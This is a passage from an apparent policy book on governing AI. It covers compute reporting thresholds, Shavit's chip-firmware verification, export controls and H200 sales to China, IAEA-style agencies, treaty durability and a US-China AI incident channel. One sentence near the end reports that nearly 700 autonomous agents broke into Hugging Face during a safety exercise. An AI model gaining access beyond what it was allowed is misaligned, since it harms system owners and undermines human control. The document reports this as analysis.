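The independence of British regulators depends on ministers' restraint and on ordinary statutes, which a government with a majority in Parliament can usually change. In January 2025, ministers who wanted more emphasis on economic growth pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority. They appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair while the authority was investigating cloud computing, a market in which Amazon is one of the two largest suppliers. Bokkerink agreed to go, so his removal did not test how well the law would have protected him.

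## Oversight of computing power

A regulator can only judge the models it knows about, and it usually learns about them from the companies that build them. Researchers who wanted a more reliable source of information turned to the hardware. Someone can copy a trained model in minutes, but the chips that train it are expensive and fill a building. Compute governance refers to policies that track these chips, influence who gets them, or restrict what people do with them.

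*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., February 2024) is the fullest statement of the early ideas about overseeing computing power. Six of its 19 authors had also worked on the licensing white paper, and five were at OpenAI. The paper describes a dozen possible mechanisms without prescribing any, and its authors disagreed about which would be desirable.

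### Why chips looked governable

An AI supercomputer of that time contained tens of thousands of chips and used as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes. Its owner needed permits, a large power connection and sometimes billions of dollars, so officials had a good chance of finding it. They could also deny people access, because whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user. A published idea is much harder to control. Sastry and colleagues gave the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

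Chips are also easy to count, and manufacturers publish their speed. Very few companies make the best ones. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type most AI developers use. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply.

Satellite photographs can show officials a data centre but not what its computers are doing, and most large data centres mainly do work other than AI. An owner determined to hide a data centre might also build it underground. Some dangerous models, such as the drug-discovery program that proposed chemical weapons, need little computing power.

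A bad government could control chips as easily as a good one. Sastry and colleagues addressed their paper to policymakers, whom they defined as "(ideally legitimate) authorities", and warned that compute governance could also prop up the powerful and entrench authoritarian regimes.

### Reports of large training runs

The mildest mechanism is a duty to report. In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark suggested using compute as an early warning. Officials who knew where companies were using a lot of it would know who was likely to release a powerful language model. They could roughly estimate compute use from published papers, without access to companies' internal information.

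They wanted government to do this partly because they expected it to last. They wrote that a think tank's project might end in a few years, whereas a mandated government function has more of a guaranteed long-term focus. They worried more that an office would survive but have too little contact with policymakers for anyone to use its findings.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, made early warning a legal duty. Companies had to tell the government about any current or planned training run above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also had to describe how they protected the model and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. No publicly known model had reached the 10²⁶ threshold when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

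The main threshold is easier to picture as a number of chips. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If each one does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run at the threshold needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. With 25,000 chips, that takes 116 days. At the power consumption Sastry and colleagues give for Nvidia's servers, these chips would draw about 32 megawatts before cooling. That is hard to hide from an electricity company.

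The order also required owners to report the existence and location of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, which could finish the same run in 29 days. A company with 25,000 chips would therefore have to report its training run but not its cluster. If it didn't report the run, officials would have no cluster report to alert them and might well not notice.

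### What a government learns from a report

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company from the licensing example, reports its training run of 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP before it begins. With 25,000 chips the run takes 156 days, so officials get about five months' notice. They learn who is training the model, roughly how large it will be and how the company plans to protect it from theft.

Knowing how much compute will be used to train a model is not enough to tell what the model will be able to do. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as compute grows, but particular abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. Test results come later, and *The Closing Window* points out that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities.

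A competent government could still use the five months to book testers, check Larkfield's security and warn hospitals that better hacking tools might be coming. The order did not give officials the power to stop the run, so if they thought it too dangerous, they would have to persuade the company to stop it or find that power in another law.

Sastry and colleagues warned that a collection of such reports would attract commercial and foreign spies. An official who left the regulator for a competing company could also take valuable knowledge along. A president's adviser who owns shares in Larkfield's main rival would learn the approximate launch date before investors did. A president who wanted a favour would know when Larkfield most needed a permit for its new data centre, but would need a second power, such as control over that permit, to put pressure on the company. A reporting duty is therefore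 safer than a licensing power if a government abuses it, but it can still do harm.

### Identity checks and chip registries

A government that doesn't want to rely on AI developers' honesty can ask the companies that rent chips to developers. Most developers use the cloud, and outside China three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate that market. These companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they know which accounts use a lot of compute. "Know your customer" rules, borrowed from banking, would require them to verify customers' identities and report very large jobs. Executive Order 14110 called for such checks on foreign customers.

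Cloud companies could also enforce rules by refusing to run a large model until the developer submitted an audit. Sastry and colleagues proposed that regulators decide who gets access, because a cloud company earns more by granting it.

A chip registry would cover developers that own their hardware. The factory would give each chip an identifier, every seller would record where the chip went, and auditors would look for missing chips. Secretly manufacturing unregistered chips would be extremely difficult because so few factories can make the chips at all. Sastry and colleagues asked how "corrupt or oppressive policymakers" might misuse the registry, and thought that question should be answered before anyone builds one.

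"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" proposes general safeguards for controls on computing power: exempt small-scale computing, protect private data, review the controls periodically, follow fair procedures, and use the controls only where acting after the harm would be too late. These safeguards rely on a government following its own rules and would do little to restrain one that doesn't.

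### Shavit's records on chips

Governments can know who has the chips without knowing what was trained on them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to check whether companies follow rules about the size of a training run, the data used, or the abilities of the finished model, without making them reveal their models.

The scheme starts with a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the chip. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory. It then computes a hash of the copy, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and stores the hash where an inspector can read it later. The chip's owner keeps the copy.

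The owner also keeps a training transcript, which records the data, the settings and saved versions of the model. Inspectors later choose chips at random and ask for the transcript that matches each hash. To check that the transcript is genuine, they re-run short stretches of the training on a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The inspectors learn whether the run obeyed the rules, and the company's data stays secret.

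Shavit's scheme works only if the inspectors know about all the chips, so it also requires a directory that records each chip's owners from the factory onward. Inspectors would sometimes have to examine a chip physically, because someone with unlimited access to it can defeat its electronic protections but will probably leave marks.

The number of inspections is surprisingly small for the largest runs. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips uses 25,000 of them for a forbidden run. The firmware saves a copy once every ten days on average, so after 30 days about 95% of those chips hold at least one. An inspector who picks a chip at random finds evidence with probability

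0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 0.24

and the chance that nine inspections all miss is 0.76⁹, or about 8%. If the company uses only 7,900 chips and trains for a year, inspectors need about 30 inspections over the year for a 90% chance of catching it. Only copies from after the run has passed the legal limit count as evidence, so Shavit designed the calculation for runs that reach at least twice the limit.

Smaller training runs are much harder to detect. Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year to find runs of about 10²⁵ operations among ten million faster chips. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Few proposals for AI oversight include such a concrete staffing estimate.

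Shavit also acknowledged gaps in the proposal. Nobody had a reliable way to detect a cleverly forged transcript. Companies already owned hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary features, and no one could easily tell AI training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. If a company completed a forbidden run anyway, it could copy the model without leaving a trace on the monitored chips.

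### How the reporting duty ended

The government began with the simplest mechanism, reporting. In January 2024 the White House said it had started to require reports from companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about wartime supplies. That September the Commerce Department proposed collecting them every quarter, but it had not finished the rule by 20 January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the executive order behind the requirement. A company that started our 116-day run on 1 October 2024 would no longer have had a duty to report by the time the run ended.

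The new administration argued that the order put unnecessary burdens on AI companies and threatened American leadership. People can reasonably disagree about the order as a whole, which ran to more than a hundred pages, but its reporting duty was a small burden for the few rich companies it affected.

Companies still gave officials some of the information voluntarily. Anthropic told the government about Fable 5 before releasing it in 2026, as other companies did with some of their models. But these companies could decide what to disclose and when, and another company might choose to disclose nothing. California put the 10²⁶ figure into a state law in 2025, which a president can't revoke by executive order.

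The federal duty was less durable than Whittlestone and Clark had expected government work to be, because a president, not Congress, had imposed it.

### The chip diffusion rule

Export controls have lasted better. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China to slow China's military use of AI. A year later it closed some loopholes by covering weaker chips and more countries through which people might resell chips, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. The controls rest on a 2018 statute and have support in both parties, so Trump kept most of them.

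The main measure to be abandoned was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with broad exemptions for 18 close partners and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, announced that it would not enforce the rule.

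BIS said the AI Diffusion Rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The concern about relations had some basis, as the European Commission had complained in January that the rule treated some EU members worse than others. But as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes, BIS only announced a plan to rescind the rule and did not say what might replace it. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

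Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips during those eighteen months, but they could apparently rent them in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. BIS had warned in 2025 that renting chips to Chinese developers might break other rules if their models could have military uses. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares BIS to a young lawyer who threw out his shared house's toaster before buying another.

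The new rule, which BIS released on 16 November 2026, addresses this rental market. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the rule is far stricter than Biden's reporting threshold. The rule also brings back identity checks by requiring data centres to find out who owns their customers, but the aim is now to keep China from using the chips rather than to warn officials about dangerous models.

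BIS also maintained that its rules had forbidden this kind of rental since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. A Singapore company that relied on the published advice could now learn that it had been breaking the law for three years. BIS said the new rule was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction, which WilmerHale took as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it.

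### Selling chips to China

US policy on chip exports to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips in China. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that a federal statute forbids charging for export licences.

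In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. This time officials found a better legal way to collect the money. The chips would go from TSMC in Taiwan to the United States, where an independent third party would test them and the government would charge a 25% import tariff before they went on to China.

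The formal rules followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions: sales must not reduce supplies for American customers, shipments to China must not exceed half of Nvidia's domestic sales of the chip, and buyers must pass checks. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

The administration had a strategic argument for selling China some advanced chips. According to Firstpost, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the sales would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, added that export controls should change as technology does. The United States also keeps some influence over Chinese developers if they depend on American chips.

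Lawmakers and former officials of both parties thought the drawbacks of selling H200 chips to China outweighed the benefits. The H200 was not the newest chip, but it was far from obsolete. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips of the same generation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). The US government later cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. The H200 calculates about as fast as the H100, so a company with 75,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days.

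Few chips crossed the border at first. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that none had done so by 24 February. On 14 July Kessler told a House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was holding back shipments, partly because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips.

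Sales then rose quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied hardest for the sales, had left the company the week before.

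The payments are probably too small to drive the policy, since a quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million and the federal government spends about $7 trillion a year. The greater damage is to the credibility of the controls. If a chip is too dangerous for a foreign army to have, a tariff doesn't make it safer, and other governments can reasonably conclude that American security rules are negotiable. The administration gave them more evidence in November 2025, when it suspended for one year a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies as part of trade talks with China (K&L Gates, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2025).

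Huang's access to the president also raises the concern of industry capture. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* treats the H200 decision as a sign of the strong personal relationship he had built with Trump. Nvidia's intention and lobbying are clear, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires that the policy moved away from the public interest, and Sacks and his critics disagreed about whether it had.

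Chinese developers may also be evading the controls. US officials have accused DeepSeek and others of training on banned Blackwell chips, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting the same. If that is right, denying people chips is harder for governments than the early proposals suggested, even with few manufacturers and broad political support.

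### Who would hold the keys

When Trump revoked Biden's order, the reporting duty ended, but TSMC continued to make most of the world's best chips, so a later government could still monitor or restrict them. This will remain possible as long as the chip industry stays concentrated, which may not be very long if China succeeds in building a rival industry.

Rules built into hardware could also outlast a government. Sastry and colleagues described chips that carry a digital licence, which a regulator would renew periodically, perhaps through the manufacturer. A chip would slow down or stop if its licence expired. New firmware could change the permitted uses. They called the idea highly speculative and thought it might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

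A president can't remove such a feature from a million chips already in use, but he may be able to change what it does. The chips accept only firmware signed with a secret cryptographic key, so whoever holds the key controls how the feature works. In June 2026 the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models, but the company still had to switch them off itself. An official with the key could have turned off the chips directly, before a court heard about it.

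If the licences lapse through neglect, all the chips either stop or run without restriction, depending on the default their designers set. A government that often changes its mind could revise the permitted uses every month.

Shavit's records are much less dangerous than a switch, because they can't stop a chip from working. The scheme also can't detect small training runs, which Shavit noted would limit overreach by an authoritarian government. Shavit called it non-coercive because the chip owner has to take part willingly. That is true between countries, but a company has little choice if its own government makes the records compulsory.

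The manufacturer could hold the key instead. Nvidia tried a similar control in 2021, when it used firmware to stop buyers of one graphics card from mining cryptocurrency at full speed, but it then accidentally released software that removed the limit. Nvidia also depends on the government for export licences, so it might struggle to refuse a president who wanted to use the key.

Sastry and colleagues considered dividing control by requiring several parties to sign before a very large training run could start. The United States protects nuclear weapons with a similar arrangement. But if every signature is necessary, each party can block a run for its own reasons. It would be safer to let chips run by default and require several signatures to stop them, though a dangerous run could then continue while the parties argued. The parties would also have to be independent of one another. Since *Trump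 v. Slaughter*, one president might in practice control the signatures of two federal agencies.

Manufacturers could build chips that communicate quickly within a small group and slowly with everything else, which would make very large training runs impractical. This limit would be permanent and need no key, so a president could not abuse it. However, an honest regulator also could not raise it for a good project or lower it when better algorithms made smaller groups dangerous.

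Foreign buyers also care who can disable their chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that someone could track or disable the H20 remotely, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches. Beijing had similar fears about the H200 because the tariff arrangement routed the chips to China through American territory, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. If Washington really could disable exported chips, buyers in many countries would have a good reason to choose Huawei, whose chips the scheme would not control.

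## An international agency modelled on the IAEA

A country that fears Washington could disable its chips might still accept inspections by an international body in which it had a vote. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has about 180 member states. It was founded in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody used it to make weapons.

### How nuclear inspections work

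Most of the agency's inspections stem from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each of these others signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, declares what nuclear material it has and where, and keeps accounts of every movement. Inspectors visit, measure the material and compare it with the accounts. They leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves anything between visits. They try to notice quickly if about 8 kg of plutonium goes missing, which the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

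The director general reports suspected violations to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and reserves seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. The Board votes on whether a state has broken its agreement, and can then report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto this. These are the same five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

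The IAEA can withdraw its technical help from an offender, but it has no soldiers and can't fine anyone. An inspector who is turned away can only report it.

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily let the IAEA inspect some of their civilian sites, but it does not inspect their weapons. This exemption makes the IAEA an awkward model for AI, because American and Chinese companies build most frontier models and an agency that exempted those two countries would have little to inspect.

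### What the AI proposals borrowed

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman and two of his co-founders, follows the IAEA model most closely. It proposes an international authority over every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer released a model. Companies would first adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them compulsory. The authority would deal only with threats to humanity's existence and leave other questions, such as what a model may say, to individual countries.

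The authority's own staff would presumably do the inspecting. The proposal doesn't identify who would punish a government, such as that of the United States or China, for refusing them entry. Altman and his colleagues also argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, which might still fail. An authority that must find every project above a threshold needs a milder form of that surveillance.

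A month earlier, Gary Marcus and Stanford researcher Anka Reuel had proposed a less intrusive body in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. Marcus's *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* quotes the core of the idea, a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency in which governments, companies and academics would look for technical and political solutions together. That description includes no inspectors or penalties. If a leading power ignored the agency, the others could only carry on without it. Altman liked the idea, and Marcus recalled with some surprise that Altman interrupted to support it at the May 2023 Senate hearing.

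Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned that officials could use such an agency to monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. This objection is stronger against the international authority OpenAI proposed than against a research body that depends on cooperation.

In July 2023 a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities separated the possible jobs of an international body. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four models:

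- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would give more countries access to advanced AI, and could offer that access as a reward for accepting rules.
- An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to work on making AI safe.

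Only the Governance Organization might carry out inspections. Ho and colleagues described monitoring that ranged from self-reporting by countries, as under the Paris climate agreement, to international inspections of large data centres. They expected more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on. Other states would punish non-compliance by withholding AI technology or computing power, or by refusing imports. These penalties are weakest against a leading AI power, which already has the technology and probably sells it to everyone else. Ho and colleagues thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, though they hoped that safety might be a shared interest.

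### Certifying whole countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues tried to avoid the most intrusive inspections. National regulators would inspect their own companies, and the International AI Organization would check the regulators and certify the countries that passed. Members could refuse goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell that country advanced chips.

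The idea comes mainly from aviation. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it can't ground a plane. The American aviation regulator can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if it decides the country's oversight falls below the UN agency's standards. China and the European Union have similar policies, so a country that wants its planes to land in the largest markets has a strong reason to comply.

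Trager and colleagues suggested that certified countries license models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Small countries could hire the organisation's inspectors instead of building their own agencies. Keeping foreign inspectors away from the leading companies would also protect technical secrets that some states would otherwise try to learn through inspections.

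The scheme relies heavily on good national regulators. Trager and colleagues presumed that the leading AI states had begun to regulate, and thought that systems combining licensing with legal liability would probably emerge in the coming years. They considered it reasonable to expect the United States and China, the two states that mattered most, to develop "highly capable domestic regulatory agencies", though they did not assume that every state could do so.

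By late 2026 the United States still had no licensing agency for AI, so an honest auditor could not have certified it. China might have come closer to formally qualifying, because since 2023 it has required companies to register many public AI services with its internet regulator, though that regulator is hardly independent of the government. Other members would have had to decide whether to ban products made with American AI, which by then included much of the world's software, and most would probably have delayed the decision.

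A captured regulator would be harder for the organisation to spot than a missing one. If Larkfield's licence depends on a phone call from the White House, the auditors will still find a sound statute and well-trained examiners. Trager and colleagues wanted the audits to check results as well as laws, as international audits of money-laundering controls do. Auditors might then catch a regulator that never refuses anyone, but they would have much more trouble proving why one application took longer than another.

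### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, checked the declared material and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same site. The inspectors had no routine right to look in buildings that Iraq hadn't declared. They discovered the scale of the programme only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and the Security Council had ordered it to let them in.

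In response to this failure, the IAEA asserted its right to demand special inspections of undeclared sites, and in 1997 it introduced an extra agreement that gives inspectors wider access. It also began to use information from national intelligence services. To persuade countries to share this information, the agency limited how many staff could see it and punished leaks, as Trager and colleagues describe. It kept its own ability to judge whether the information was true.

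That ability was useful in 2003, after the United States had claimed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The agency showed that documents about a supposed uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. But American forces invaded Iraq about two weeks later, so the IAEA's competence and independence did not restrain its most powerful member.

North Korea shows what can happen when inspectors do catch a country. In 1992 they found that its account of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. They asked to see two more sites, and North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal a day before the withdrawal took effect, and left the IAEA itself in 1994. A deal with the United States kept inspectors at its main reactor until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. The next month it announced again that it was leaving the treaty.

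The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea claimed to need only one more day because it had served the rest in 1993. The IAEA's Board of Governors reported the matter to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon.

The agency also has ordinary problems with capacity. According to Quartz, its director general said in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology had made it hard to keep up with inspections.

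### Promises that outlast a government

A defender of the AI proposals might reply that no agreement could have restrained Iraq or North Korea, because both were dictatorships trying to get a bomb. That argument is harder to make about the Iran nuclear deal, because the United States was the first country to leave it.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment and accept unusually thorough inspections. In return, the other parties lifted many sanctions. President Obama did not submit the deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have needed two-thirds of the votes. During the talks, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel such an agreement with "the stroke of a pen".

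Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. His objections had some substance, as the main limits would expire after ten to fifteen years and the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles. But his withdrawal also showed that complying with an agreement does not ensure that the other side will keep it. Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, not far below the 90% typically used in weapons.

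When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iranian negotiators wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. American officials answered that no president could legally give one. Even Senate approval would not have fully solved this problem. In 2002 President George W. Bush left a missile defence treaty that the Senate had approved thirty years earlier, after giving six months' notice.

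A promise between states is credible only if later governments are likely to keep it too. Some arithmetic shows how quickly the risk adds up. As an illustration, suppose that an AI agreement needs three states, that each has a 5% chance of leaving in any year, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all three remain after ten years is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. There is an even chance that the agreement will end within about four and a half years. The 5% figure is not especially gloomy. If there is a one-in-five chance that a president will withdraw during each four-year term, the yearly risk is about 5.4%.

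| Assumption | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---:|
| Each state has a 5% yearly risk, independently | 21% |
| Exit costs reduce the yearly risk to 2.5% | 47% |
| Exit costs reduce it to 1% | 74% |
| 5% risk, but all three leave together or not at all | 60% |
| 5% risk, independent, and any two states can continue | 65% |

Strong penalties for leaving therefore matter a great deal. Trager and colleagues suggested that each country write the trade restrictions into its own law as a condition of getting a certificate. Punishing a country that left would then be the default, and governments would need to change their laws to avoid it. They cited research by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that most international treaties had failed to achieve their aims but that those with trade or financial enforcement were more likely to succeed. But strong penalties also make governments more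 reluctant to join, and a president who dislikes an agreement may be willing to accept them.

The agreement is more likely to survive if the same events make all three states leave at once than if they leave independently, because the departures are concentrated in fewer years. This holds only if each state's annual risk of leaving stays at 5%. If each government expects the others to leave and prepares to get out first, that risk might rise to 8%, and the agreement's chance of lasting ten years would fall to about 8%.

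Even if two states could carry on without the third, the 65% in the last row falls back to 21% if one departure makes the others leave. Trager and colleagues warned that the departure of a few key markets might set off a cascade that weakened or ended their scheme.

### Iran and its inspectors since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, the first such finding in nearly twenty years. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the last inspectors left in early July. Before the attacks, the agency could account for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which it estimated at about 440 kg, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. After the attacks, it could no longer verify where the uranium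 was.

Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to resume inspections. UN sanctions returned later that month after Britain, France and Germany had used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal. Inspectors got back into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. In November the IAEA's Board demanded that Iran account for its uranium, and Iran declared the September agreement over. A year later, Trump was still telling Xi Jinping that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon.

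The inspectors did their job by finding and reporting serious violations. But a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will also notice that other countries bombed the declared sites. An international register of AI data centres would likewise show where they are. The United States and China might share that information if both thought they were safe from attack, but a weaker country would have less reason to.

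### Washington and the United Nations

In March 2024 the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and more than 120 countries joined it. The American position had largely reversed by September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI".

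The administration was open to some kinds of international verification. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He objected mainly to other countries having a say over American AI.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, neither of which can inspect a company or punish a country. One is a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI, and the other is a Global Dialogue in which governments and others can discuss it. The panel is similar to the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues described, and they had warned that politics could interfere with such a body. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

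At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

### The dialogue with China

The United States has been more willing to talk to China directly. On 20 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that export controls on chips were not part of the talks.

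Trump and Xi agreed in Washington that week to regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and to a communication channel for incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

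Deciding when to use the channel was harder. Berkowitz noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. A good candidate had occurred that summer, when nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert.

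Triolo thought both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff to run the channel. The United States has no general federal duty to report such incidents, and American officials can't warn Beijing about an accident that a company hasn't disclosed. So even this modest arrangement depends on the domestic capacity that the larger proposals assumed.

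Bessent described broader aims on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

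Three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department released its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and China threatened countermeasures. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In his published remarks, Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

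The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump as saying in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant it as a compliment, but a commitment that depends on his being in charge isn't credible, since he has about two years left in office.

The point about military decisions may last longer. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump cancelled much of Biden's AI policy but accepted a similar principle with China, probably because neither country wants a machine to start a war.

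### Arms control without trust

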